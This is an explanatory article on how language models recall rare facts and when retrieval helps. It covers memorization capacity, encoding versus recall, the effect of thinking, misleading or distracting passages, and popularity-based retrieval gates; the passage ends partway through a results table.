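Increasing model size from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 0.33 on climate change but only 0.14 on the obscure topic. Going from 70 to 405 billion adds 0.23 on both. Someone studying small models could therefore easily conclude that size helps only with popular subjects, when the benefit for rare ones comes at larger sizes.

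The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores, and model size alone accounts for 42%. At 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 averaged 0.05, a difference that neither variable can explain. Below some size, models stop recalling references and fill in a template. For example, eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

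Smith and colleagues estimate that a quality of 0.90 on rural dropout prevention would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their rounded published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are tens of thousands of times smaller than 10¹⁸, so none of these extrapolations deserves much weight. Besides being mentioned less often, obscure topics have fewer papers to choose from, which makes the task harder. A model can answer a broad request with the most famous papers. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the 405-billion version. But OpenAlex lists only 32 works on rural dropout prevention, so a perfect list of ten would cover nearly a third of them.

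Smith and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because facts interfere with each other. A model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions in its internal space overlap, and reading out one fact also picks up a little of many others. In a space with N dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions. Larger models have less of this noise, and frequent facts have a stronger signal. The researchers present this explanation as motivation for the formula, and other explanations could fit the same data.

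### How much a model can hold

Models might fail on rare facts because they lack the capacity to store them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity using invented people, whose details no model could guess. They drew each birth date from 67,200 possibilities, so specifying one takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A birth city (200 options), university (300), major (100) and employer (263) take another 31 bits, for a total of about 47 bits per person, not counting the name.

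The researchers wrote these details up as English biographies, trained models on them from scratch, and used each model's accuracy to calculate how much information it must hold. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter, or about one person for every 23 parameters. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

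Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which contain a known amount of information and no patterns to learn. They then calculated how many fewer bits it would take to encode the strings with the model than without it. As the dataset grew, this saving rose and then leveled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity. Their figure is higher than the one from biographies, possibly because it measures memorized strings rather than facts that a model can use in an answer.

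In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier estimates came from models that were trained too little and tuned too narrowly. With up to 40,000 exposures per fact, they found that the width a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But each new entity in their setup also adds a row to the model's table of word vectors, which held 99% of all parameters in the largest test. When they counted every parameter, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on all but the smallest datasets, close to the 2024 figure. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, far fewer than Wikipedia contains.

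Models do eventually run out of space for the rarest facts. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the number of facts a model stores grows linearly with its size, and Basareh and colleagues cite its estimate that memorizing Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters. For facts that are less rare, how often they appear in training seems to matter more than space. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared only 100 times in training. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a further factor of 20, but for facts seen 1,000 times it fell by a factor of only 1.3.

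Ordinary web text is full of junk and seldom repeats an obscure fact 1,000 times. In these experiments, simply adding a marker to the start of every useful text, like the site name that comes with a web page, cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

### Stored facts that a model can't produce

The evidence so far relies on accuracy, which doesn't distinguish between a model lacking a fact and failing to give it. Li interprets low scores mainly as missing knowledge, but also says Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8 because the later version declines to answer more often. A model may also attempt an answer and fail to recall a fact that its weights contain.

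*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models store a fact in their weights (*encoding*) separately from whether they can produce it when asked (*recall*). The tests covered 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

- **Encoding:** The model receives the page's text up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and must continue it. Chat models don't always continue a text as expected, so another version of the test ends the passage with a question instead. The model passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right in either version, out of eight tries at each.
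- **Recall:** The model receives no context and must answer four questions. Two ask where Oasis played its first gig, in different words, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model passes only if it is right more than half the time on all four.

The encoding test never allows *thinking*, the text that many current models write before they answer. Calderon and colleagues ran the recall test both with and without thinking.

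The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of those. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of popular facts, taken from the most-viewed fifth of pages, and 94.5% of rare facts, taken from the least-viewed fifth. Recall differed more than encoding. Without thinking, the model recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking added 11.3 points on popular facts and 20.1 on rare ones.

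| Gemini 3 Pro, per 100 facts | Popular | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Encoded and recalled without thinking | 84.2 | 59.8 |
| Encoded, gained by thinking | 11.2 | 19.0 |
| Encoded but not recalled even with thinking | 4.1 | 15.7 |

When Gemini 3 Pro answered without thinking, it failed on about 40 of every 100 rare facts, though it had encoded about 35 of those 40. When a model like this fails on a rare fact, it has usually learned the fact.

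Smaller models often fail on rare facts because they never encoded them. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the version with 27 billion failed to encode 23%. Recall failures became more common as encoding improved, peaking at 40% without thinking. The models that Kandpal and Mallen tested were probably more like the smaller Gemmas than Gemini 3 Pro, so their results and these can both be right.

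Results on reversed questions also suggest that models hold facts they can't produce. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, but 74% when it reversed that order. When models only had to pick the answer from four options, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and easier for nine.

### Doubts about the encoding test

A hundred words of context can help a model either recall a fact or guess it. For example, a paragraph about a Manchester band in the early 1990s narrows down the possible venues considerably. Calderon and colleagues tried to select answers that nobody could guess from the text, and the smallest Gemma failed on 85% of facts, which shows that the context doesn't reveal most answers. But a stronger model also guesses better. Running the same test on facts from after a model's training would show how much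 of the 94.5% comes from guessing.

The two tests also have different pass marks. A model passes the encoding test if it succeeds in either version, but it must answer all four questions correctly to pass the recall test. This difference explains some of the gap between the encoding rate of 94.5% and the recall rate of 63.3%. Comparing recall of popular and rare facts is fairer because the same rule applies to both, but a strict rule can magnify a small difference. If success on each of the four questions were independent, pass rates of about 96% and 89% per question would produce the recall rates of 84.6% and 63.3%. Because the four questions concern the same fact, the rule magnifies the difference less than this calculation suggests.

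"Rare" has a narrow meaning here too, because every fact comes from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training and may repeat several times. A fact from a little-read Wikipedia page is much easier to learn than one that appears only in a local newspaper or a company's records. Li's most obscure tier, which includes questions about researchers with few citations, may be closer to the latter. Even the best models answered only about 22% to 28% of those questions correctly, and Li suspects that some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. The finding that models encode nearly everything therefore applies to facts on Wikipedia, and models have probably never stored much of the information that isn't there.

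### Why thinking helps with simple questions

Thinking can help a model recall a fact even when the question has no steps to work through, though it isn't obvious why. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared models with thinking switched on and off, keeping the weights the same, on 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. Thinking increased the share of questions that a model got right at least once in up to 100 tries, in some cases nearly doubling it. So thinking also helps models reach answers they would otherwise be unlikely to give, even over many tries.

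Part of the benefit of thinking doesn't depend on what the model writes. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to match the original length. On a single try, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the extra length must matter. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each word it reads or writes, so more words give it more computation before it answers. On SimpleQA, however, the benefit grew only up to about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of filler and then declined.

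The rest of the benefit seems to come from related facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking answered "Jitari Malla" when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from the model's thinking, deleted any that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest with thinking switched off. The model again answered correctly, but when given meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. Counting down a list is arguably a step of reasoning, so this isn't the cleanest example, but across both datasets such lists of facts helped clearly more than filler of similar length.

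This may also be why GenRead, in which a model writes its own background passages, helped GPT-3 in the 2022 study but did little for small models. Such passages can draw only on what the model has already stored. The results of Calderon and colleagues fit this too. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those it hadn't encoded.

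Models can also invent facts while thinking. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check each fact stated in the thinking separately. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

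Keeping only the attempts with correct facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA from 27.9% to 31.3%. This makes little sense as a practical method yet, because a system that can search the web to check those facts could search for the answer instead.

### A third option besides answering at once and searching

In 2022, a system could either answer immediately or retrieve a passage. Now it can also let the model think before answering, which needs no index and adds no outside text that might mislead it. Thinking takes time and computation, though, and Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models needed it for only 10% to 20% of facts. Thinking about every question would therefore waste most of that effort, just as searching for every question can.

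Thinking doesn't always help, either. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without it, and accuracy rose in 18 pairs. The average gain was 2.3 points, and results ranged from a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's accuracy probably fell because it declined to answer more often. Thinking helped most on moderately hard facts and gave no benefit in the most obscure tier. In Smith and colleagues' test, thinking lowered the quality of references from Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B.

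Better training may improve these results. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes tests of four reasoning models, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The researchers concluded that such models don't reason as well as they can about factual questions by default, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can teach them to recall more of what they know.

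Whether a model should think or search depends on why it would otherwise fail. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro gets about 79 of every 100 rare Wikipedia facts right, up from about 60. The other 21 need a search, including about 16 that the model has encoded but still can't recall. For a small model, or for facts that Wikipedia doesn't cover, the weights are much more likely to lack the answer, and extra thinking mostly increases the chance that the model will make one up.

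## When retrieved passages mislead

A search supplies a missing fact only if it returns a passage that states the fact and the model reads the passage correctly. Mallen and colleagues found that when retrieval changed a correct GPT-3 answer to a wrong one, the most common reason was that the passage was about the wrong person or thing.

### Wrong subjects, missing facts and misreadings

When asked for Michael Shelley's occupation, GPT-3 correctly answered from memory that he is a singer-songwriter. The retriever then supplied a page about an applied mathematician with the same name, and GPT-3 changed its answer to match. The question doesn't specify which Michael Shelley, so a person given that page would probably have made the same mistake. GPT-3's mistake about Zijah Sokolović is harder to excuse because the retrieved page was about someone with a different name. GPT-3 correctly answered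 from memory that Sokolović was born in Sarajevo, but when the retriever returned a page about Ali Sokol, a Yugoslav lung specialist, it gave Sokol's birthplace instead.

A passage can also mislead when it is about the right subject but lacks the needed fact. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 which educational institution George H.W. Bush attended. Without retrieval, it correctly answered Yale. When given a passage BM25 had retrieved about Bush's presidential library, which is on the Texas A&M University campus, it answered "Texas A&M University".

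Sometimes a retrieved passage contains the words of the answer but not the fact. For the question of who produced *The Faculty*, GPT-3 received a passage that mentions Robert Rodriguez, the accepted answer, only as the film's director. The search counts as a hit, although nobody could learn from the passage who produced the film.

Models, especially small ones, also misread good passages. Maekawa and colleagues gave Flan-T5-small, a Google model with 60 million parameters, a passage describing Susanna Wesley as the daughter of Samuel Annesley and Mary White and the mother of John and Charles Wesley. Asked for Charles Wesley's mother, the model answered "Mary White". Small models tended to pick a name close to the question's words. Still, Flan-T5-small got 78.1% of questions right when given the correct passage, so bad searches probably cause more errors than bad reading.

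### How much depends on the passage

In the 2022 study, the 42% of searches that succeeded raised GPT-3's accuracy from about 51% to 84%, while those that failed lowered it from about 22% to 10%.

If GPT-3 had followed the passage only when it contained an accepted answer, it would have scored

0.42 × 84% + 0.58 × 22% ≈ 48%

The 48% is calculated from rounded published figures, so it could be off by about a point. Always following the passage gives 41%, and a perfect choice between the two answers gives 51%, so knowing whether the search had succeeded would have gained about seven of the ten points available.

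A successful search raised the score by almost three times as many points as a failed one lowered it. At those rates, always retrieving beats never retrieving if at least about a quarter of searches succeed. For a model that knows more, a larger share of searches must succeed.

No real system can apply the 48% rule directly, since checking for the accepted answer requires knowing it.

### Is it harder to find passages about rare subjects?

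Language models can readily use a rare fact when it appears in a passage they are given. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the 300 words of Wikipedia surrounding the answer to each Natural Questions item. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts. Models usually do worse on questions with few relevant training documents, but with these passages they did better on those questions than on ones with many. The researchers suggest that this is because questions about rare facts tend to be simpler.

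They then replaced the supplied text with the top three paragraphs from BM25. BM25 found an answer for a fairly high share of questions, though that share fell slightly as facts became rarer. The models still did better with BM25 than without it at every level of rarity, and gained most on rare facts.

Maekawa and colleagues measured rarity by how often Wikipedia's article summaries state a given kind of fact about a subject. Retrievers did worse on rarely stated facts, but their accuracy fell less than that of GPT-3.5 without retrieval. BM25 struggled most with rarely stated facts about often-mentioned subjects, where its top passage contained an answer less than 60% of the time. Many pages mention a former president, for example, but most don't include where he studied. Facts about a famous subject can therefore be harder to find than facts about an obscure one with a distinctive name and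 a single short article.

### Newer retrievers

In the 2022 study, BM25 beat the dense retriever Contriever on the least popular subjects. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with newer dense retrievers, including Nvidia's NV-Embed, which is built on a much larger language model.

| Share of PopQA questions with an answer in the top 10 passages | Rarest subjects | Middle group | Most popular subjects |
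|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| Contriever, retrained on rare subjects | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |

NV-Embed improved on Contriever by about ten points in the middle and popular groups but by less than three on the rarest subjects, where BM25 led. On the rarest subjects in EntityQuestions, however, BM25 and NV-Embed were level at about 48%.

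For a question about where John XIX was born, Contriever's top result was a passage about John X of Antioch, a living patriarch from Syria, instead of the correct passage about an 11th-century pope from Rome. Zhang and colleagues explain that dense retrievers rarely see such names in training and mainly match the common word "John". *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) attributes this kind of error to compressing a whole text into one list of numbers. The list often captures that the answer should be a place, for example, but not which of several similar subjects the question is about.

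To retrain Contriever, Zhang and colleagues generated questions about rare subjects and trained a second model to reconstruct each question from Contriever's embedding of it. They kept about 22,000 questions that the second model could reconstruct, expecting them to be easier to learn from. Training on the same number of randomly chosen questions about rare subjects reached 66.8% on the rarest subjects, so about two-thirds of the gain came simply from training on rare subjects. The training questions, like PopQA's, were generated from Wikidata with templates, so the benefit may be smaller for questions that people write themselves.

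The retrained retriever still had trouble with unusual spellings such as "Ern Noskó". Names like this accounted for 72% of the 50 failures the researchers inspected. BM25 can match such names exactly. A classifier that chose between the two retrievers for each question raised the score on the rarest subjects to 79.1%.

Better searches also led to better answers. On the rarest subjects, GPT-3.5 got 22.7% right without retrieval, 30.5% with BM25 and 41.4% with the retrained retriever. On the most popular subjects, BM25 lowered its accuracy from 50.3% to 42.6%, but Contriever raised it to 52.7%. Whether retrieval hurts accuracy on well-known subjects therefore depends a good deal on the retriever.

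Dense retrievers may also have trouble with particular subjects regardless of the question. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, measured how often a search on a related topic finds a subject's opening Wikipedia paragraph. For a church, the related topic might be Romanesque architecture. The paragraph competes with about 800 others, and the search succeeds if it makes the top 50:

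retrieval probability score = successful searches / all related searches

Contriever averaged only about 11%, compared with about 6% for chance. The researchers searched with whole paragraphs about the related topics, which is probably harder than looking up a named subject.

The list of numbers for a subject predicted its score fairly well, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 across eight retrievers. Developers can therefore identify hard-to-find subjects in advance and add background text to the documents that mention them. The researchers didn't compare the scores with popularity, so the low-scoring subjects may not be the obscure ones.

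### When a retriever already expects an answer

Dense retrievers are built from language models, so they have some parametric memory of their own. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether this memory affects what they retrieve. The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer and measured how strongly the retriever's underlying model expected one answer over the other:

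x = log p(expected answer) − log p(alternative answer)

For all eight retrievers, a larger x went with a larger advantage in retrieval score for the sentence containing the expected answer, with correlations from 0.21 for DPR to 0.52 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding. In a harder test, the sentence with the expected answer stated a different relation from the one in the question, while the other sentence stated the right one. The correlations were weaker, at 0.13 to 0.30, but still positive for every retriever.

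A retrieved passage isn't fully independent of what language models remember. If the retriever and the answering model have learned the same outdated fact or make the same wrong guess, the search may favor a passage that seems to confirm it. The experiments used short template sentences and one-token answers, so the size of the effect in ordinary searches is unknown. Avigad and colleagues expect the effect to grow as the underlying models learn more. However, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding had a slightly lower correlation than the 4-billion version in the main test (0.47).

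### Irrelevant passages alongside a good one

Even when one passage in the prompt contains the answer, another can distract the model. In 2024, Yoran and colleagues trained models on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages to make them harder to mislead. Some irrelevant text is harmless, and *MUDDLE* (2026) cites an earlier finding that off-topic documents can help.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, devised a way to measure how misleading an irrelevant passage is. They told a model to answer from the passage or, if it had no answer, to output "NO-RESPONSE". The score is the probability that the model answers anyway:

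distracting effect = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

The researchers then paired the correct passage for Natural Questions items with an irrelevant one. Irrelevant passages scoring above 0.8 lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points across seven models. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 75.2% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 82.6% to 71.5% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Irrelevant passages scoring below 0.2 lowered their accuracy by 1.0 and 3.2 points, respectively.

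In one example, Falcon-3-3B was asked which film featured the song "On the Road Again". One passage it was given contained the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage described the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a misconception, but the model gave that film as its answer. A language model had written the second passage to be misleading, so this is a harder test than most real searches.

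Ordinary searches return distracting passages too. The irrelevant passages that retrievers ranked highest were the most distracting to the model reading them. After a reranker, a second model, reordered the results, the irrelevant passages near the top were even more distracting. Reranking can still be worthwhile because it also moves correct passages toward the top.

Training on difficult distractors helped, but it involved a tradeoff. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with highly distracting passages in the prompts. On PopQA questions whose prompts had no relevant passage, its accuracy rose from 8.7% to 21.6%, compared with 18.0% after training on ordinary reranked search results. When the prompts did include a relevant passage, the model trained on ordinary results was more accurate (75.1%, against 71.2%). Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 50.4% with difficult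 distractors and 51.2% with ordinary results.

### Does the passage contain enough to answer?

Checking whether a passage contains the answer string requires knowing the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test that needs only the question and the retrieved text. The text is *sufficient* if it supports some plausible answer. The passage about *The Faculty* fails this test because it doesn't name a producer.

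Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer the question in 93% of 115 human-labeled examples. Searching the passages for the accepted answer's words agreed with the human labels in 81%. Hit rates are therefore a reasonable but rough guide to whether a search found useful evidence.

A retrieved passage can contain enough information to answer a question and still lead to the wrong answer. A page about Michael Shelley the mathematician supports a plausible answer to a question about another Michael Shelley's occupation, so it would probably pass a sufficiency check. Joren and colleagues acknowledge this problem with people who share a name. A sufficiency check can catch missing facts, but it won't reliably catch namesakes or false pages.

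Models often answered even when the retrieved text was insufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved text, but only 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed (34.4% to 31.2%). Retrieval should reduce abstention when it supplies the answer, but here it also led to wrong answers when the text didn't contain enough information. These are 2024 models, and current ones may behave differently.

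Refusing to answer whenever the text is insufficient would also lose many right answers. The leading models in the study got 35% to 62% of such questions right, mostly from memory. Other right answers were lucky guesses, or combined one missing piece from the text with the rest from memory. Joren and colleagues did better by using both the sufficiency judgment and the model's confidence to decide when to decline. Among the answers given, this raised the share that were correct by 2% to 10%.

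### When there is little to find

A retriever can't find a fact that its collection lacks. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports that no retrieval method found any of the answers to 500 long-tail PopQA questions in a collection of 500,000 passages. Karpukhin and colleagues used an English Wikipedia collection about 42 times as large.

Even Wikipedia and Wikidata have gaps. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) reports on a system that uses both to answer questions about images. Among 1,200 failures, 26% involved subjects missing from the collection, and 12% involved subjects that were present but that the retriever missed. A better retriever could fix only the second problem. The system was 74.3% accurate for subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views and 41.2% accurate for those with fewer than 100.

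The live web covers far more, but searching it often fails too. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) describes a test of four AI agents that could search repeatedly and open pages. They were given 200 questions from BrowseComp, a set designed to have hard-to-find answers. A language model judged that in 68% to 88% of the errors, the agent never found enough information to answer. Agents that found enough information more often were more accurate, but agents that searched more were not. A comparison of only four agents is weak evidence about the value of extra searching, but the results suggest that finding evidence remains the main difficulty.

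Pages about obscure facts may also disagree. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions among web pages that a standard quality filter would exclude from training data. Two pages disagreed even about the birth date of someone as famous as Mother Teresa, with one giving August 26, 1910 and the other August 27. The researchers kept 1,094 questions for which they found authoritative support for more than one answer, so checking a second respectable source doesn't always settle a fact. Because they selected for disagreement, this number doesn't show how common such conflicts are.

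Errors are harder to catch when few pages cover a subject. Suppose each page has a 10% chance of getting a fact wrong. A system that relies on one page will be wrong 10% of the time, but at least two of three independent pages will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. For an obscure subject, there may be only one page, or three with the same copied mistake. Someone can also deliberately mislead a system more easily about such a subject, because a false page has few accurate ones to compete with.

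## Deciding by popularity whether to retrieve

A retrieval gate runs before the search, so it must use a feature of the question to predict whether a passage will help. The gate in *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses the subject's popularity, which anyone can look up. Popularity is a useful guide, but a famous subject can have obscure facts, and well-known facts can change after a model is trained.

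### When a search is worth its cost

Let h be the hit rate, a the model's accuracy when the passage contains an accepted answer, b its accuracy when the passage doesn't, and u its unaided accuracy. A system should retrieve when

h · a + (1 − h) · b − u > c

where c is the cost of retrieving, converted into accuracy. For GPT-3 with Contriever in 2022, h was 0.42, a was 0.84 and b was 0.10. That gives 41% with a passage, against 34% unaided.

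We can find c by comparing the price of a search with the value of a right answer. Contriever's passages added $2.62 to the price of 1,000 questions, or about 0.26 cents per question. If a right answer is worth 10 cents more than a wrong one, a search has to add 2.6 points of accuracy to pay for itself. The seven-point gain was worth the money if a right answer was worth at least about 4 cents more than a wrong one.

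We can use these averages only to decide whether to retrieve for every question or for none. A popularity gate applies the rule separately at each level of popularity. Suppose a model's unaided accuracy is 10% for subjects with 100 monthly page views and rises by 15 points with each tenfold increase in views, while its accuracy with a passage is 41% throughout. The two accuracies are equal at about 12,000 views, so the system should retrieve for subjects with fewer views than that. Different assumptions can change this threshold greatly.

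| Invented example | Retrieve below |
|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 12,000 views |
| Better retriever: hit rate of 0.60 instead of 0.42 | 91,000 views |
| Better model: 15 points more accurate unaided | 1,200 views |
| Each search must add at least 5 points | 5,500 views |

A better model usually reads passages better too, so its threshold would probably fall by less than this. The hit rate h also varies with popularity. Taghavi and colleagues argue that dense retrievers also do worse on obscure subjects, which lowers h where u is lowest. A popularity threshold works only if unaided accuracy rises faster with popularity than accuracy with a passage does. If both rise at the same rate, they never cross, and the best policy is to retrieve always or never.

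### Adaptive Retrieval

Mallen and colleagues call their gate Adaptive Retrieval. It handles a question in three steps:

1. Look up the monthly page views of the question's subject.
2. Compare them with the threshold for that relation and that model.
3. If the subject is below the threshold, retrieve a passage and answer with it. Otherwise, answer without retrieval.

The researchers had already run each model on every PopQA question with and without passages, so they could test thresholds without rerunning the models. They used brute-force search on a random 75% of the questions to find the most accurate threshold for each relation, then scored the gate on the other 25%. They averaged the results over 100 random splits. The thresholds maximize accuracy alone, which amounts to setting c to zero, so any savings are a side effect.

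Separate thresholds for each relation make sense because some relations, such as country, are easy to guess at any level of popularity. They are also simple to apply to PopQA, which labels each question with its subject and relation. A system answering ordinary questions would have to identify both itself, and if it chose the wrong Michael Shelley, it would judge popularity from the wrong person's page views.

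The best result was 46.5%, from GPT-3 davinci-003, which was 5.3 points better than any fixed policy. The model wrote its own background passage (the GenRead method) when popularity was above the threshold and received a passage from Contriever when it was below.

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because their memory was seldom more reliable than a retrieved passage and the best thresholds had them retrieve almost every time. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, skipped retrieval on more than 20% of questions. The 10-billion cutoff is probably out of date, since the gain depends on how much a model knows, and Llama-3.1-8B now comes close to GPT-3's unaided score on PopQA.

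### Accuracy, cost and the best possible gate

With BM25 as the retriever, GPT-3 needed a passage for only 40% of questions. At the study's prices of $2.80 per 1,000 questions with BM25 and $0.46 without it, the average comes to

0.4 × $2.80 + 0.6 × $0.46 ≈ $1.40

which is half the price of retrieving every time. The saving doesn't apply to the version that scored 46.5%, however. GenRead cost $3.25 per 1,000 questions and Contriever $3.08, so any mixture of them costs at least as much as always using Contriever. The gate can improve accuracy or halve the cost, but these two results come from different setups.

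Savings were smaller in other settings. On the researchers' own machines, the gate cut the time per answer by up to 9%. On EntityQuestions, which has few popular subjects, it lowered GPT-3's cost by 15% while matching the accuracy of always retrieving.

A gate that always chose correctly between GPT-3's unaided answer and its answer with Contriever would reach the 51% ceiling found earlier. It would retrieve only for the 17% of questions where the passage corrects GPT-3's answer, which would cost about $0.91 per 1,000 questions.

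Adaptive Retrieval scored 46.5% by choosing between GenRead and Contriever. The ceiling for that pair may well be higher than 51%, because GenRead alone beat unaided GPT-3, so Adaptive Retrieval may have been more than five points below the best possible score.

### Famous subjects with obscure facts

Adaptive Retrieval treats every question about the same subject and relation the same way, however well known the answer is. This is a weakness for rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents mentioning the subject no longer predicts accuracy for such facts.

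Popularity is also poor at separating right answers from plausible errors, because both are more common for popular subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) groups Llama-3-8B's answers by the subject's page views. In the least popular group, 5% of answers were right, 94% were errors unconnected to anything the model had learned about the subject, and 1% were errors that drew on real associations with it. In the most popular group, 52% were right, and errors that drew on real associations rose to 14%.

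Counting how often the subject and answer appear together would be more precise, but a gate runs before the answer is known, so it can use the subject and the relation instead. Maekawa and colleagues built a dataset, WiTQA, to test whether that combination is enough. They took facts from the summaries that open Wikipedia articles and counted how often each subject appeared with each relation. George H.W. Bush ranks around the 90th percentile as a subject, but the combination of Bush and "educated at" ranks only around the 42nd.

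WiTQA has 14,837 questions on 32 relations. For each relation, the researchers drew up to 200 facts from each of seven frequency ranges, from fewer than five mentions to more than 1,000. PopQA covers little of this range. About 65% of its questions concern a subject and relation that never appeared together among the extracted facts.

Unaided accuracy rose steadily with the combined count, but not with page views. Even Flan-T5-large, with 770 million parameters, reached about 80% on combinations with more than 1,000 mentions. GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped sharply below ten mentions. The largest models could recall common kinds of facts about obscure subjects and uncommon facts about famous ones at least as often as BM25 found them. They fell behind BM25 only when both the subject and the combination were rare.

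Maekawa and colleagues therefore use a gate that retrieves with BM25 when both counts are below their thresholds and otherwise lets the model answer unaided. They chose thresholds for each relation on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, over five random splits. Accuracy improved by 10.1% for GPT-3.5, 8.1% for GPT-4 and 7.7% for Llama-2-70B over the unaided and BM25 baselines. The gate used retrieval on only 27.7% of questions for GPT-4 and 43.0% for Llama-2-70B.

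Some of this gain may come from how the models handled passages that didn't contain the answer. GPT models often replied that the context lacked the information, even when they could have answered from memory. That lowers b and makes skipping the search look better. Telling the models to fall back on memory might have recovered some of the same answers without a gate. The researchers also compared their gate only with fixed policies, not with a gate based on page views, so it is unclear how much the finer count helps.

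### Checking claims against the training text

A system can also let the model write an answer and then count how often the subject and that answer appear together. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, did this with OLMo-2, a family of open models whose training text is public. Their system uses an index that can count phrases in about 4 trillion tokens of this text within milliseconds. It makes two kinds of check:

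- **Question check:** Before the model answers, the system counts how often each name in the question appears in the training text. If the average is below 1,000, it retrieves three passages.
- **Claim check:** After each sentence, a small model extracts the claims as triples. The system then counts the 1,000-token stretches of training text that contain both the subject and the object. If a claim's count is zero, the system searches for the subject and relation, and the model rewrites the sentence.

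The claim check ignores the relation because people can word it in many ways, such as "worked at" or "employed by". Leaving the suspect object out of the search also keeps a false name from biasing the results.

One test question asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. Without retrieval, the model named the wrong director, Igor Maslennikov. The film's title is rare, so the question check triggered a search, and the model correctly named Xawery Żuławski. It then gave a made-up name for his mother, "Anna Żuławski". The two names never appear together in the training text, so the system searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and the model found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

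Min and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 questions each from 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, two benchmarks whose questions usually require combining several facts. They also tried it with models whose training text is secret, using OLMo-2's training text as a stand-in. This is reasonable because Kandpal and colleagues found that facts rare in one large collection are usually rare in others. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match an accepted one.

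| | 2Wiki: no retrieval | 2Wiki: one search | 2Wiki: QuCo-RAG | HotpotQA: no retrieval | HotpotQA: one search | HotpotQA: QuCo-RAG |
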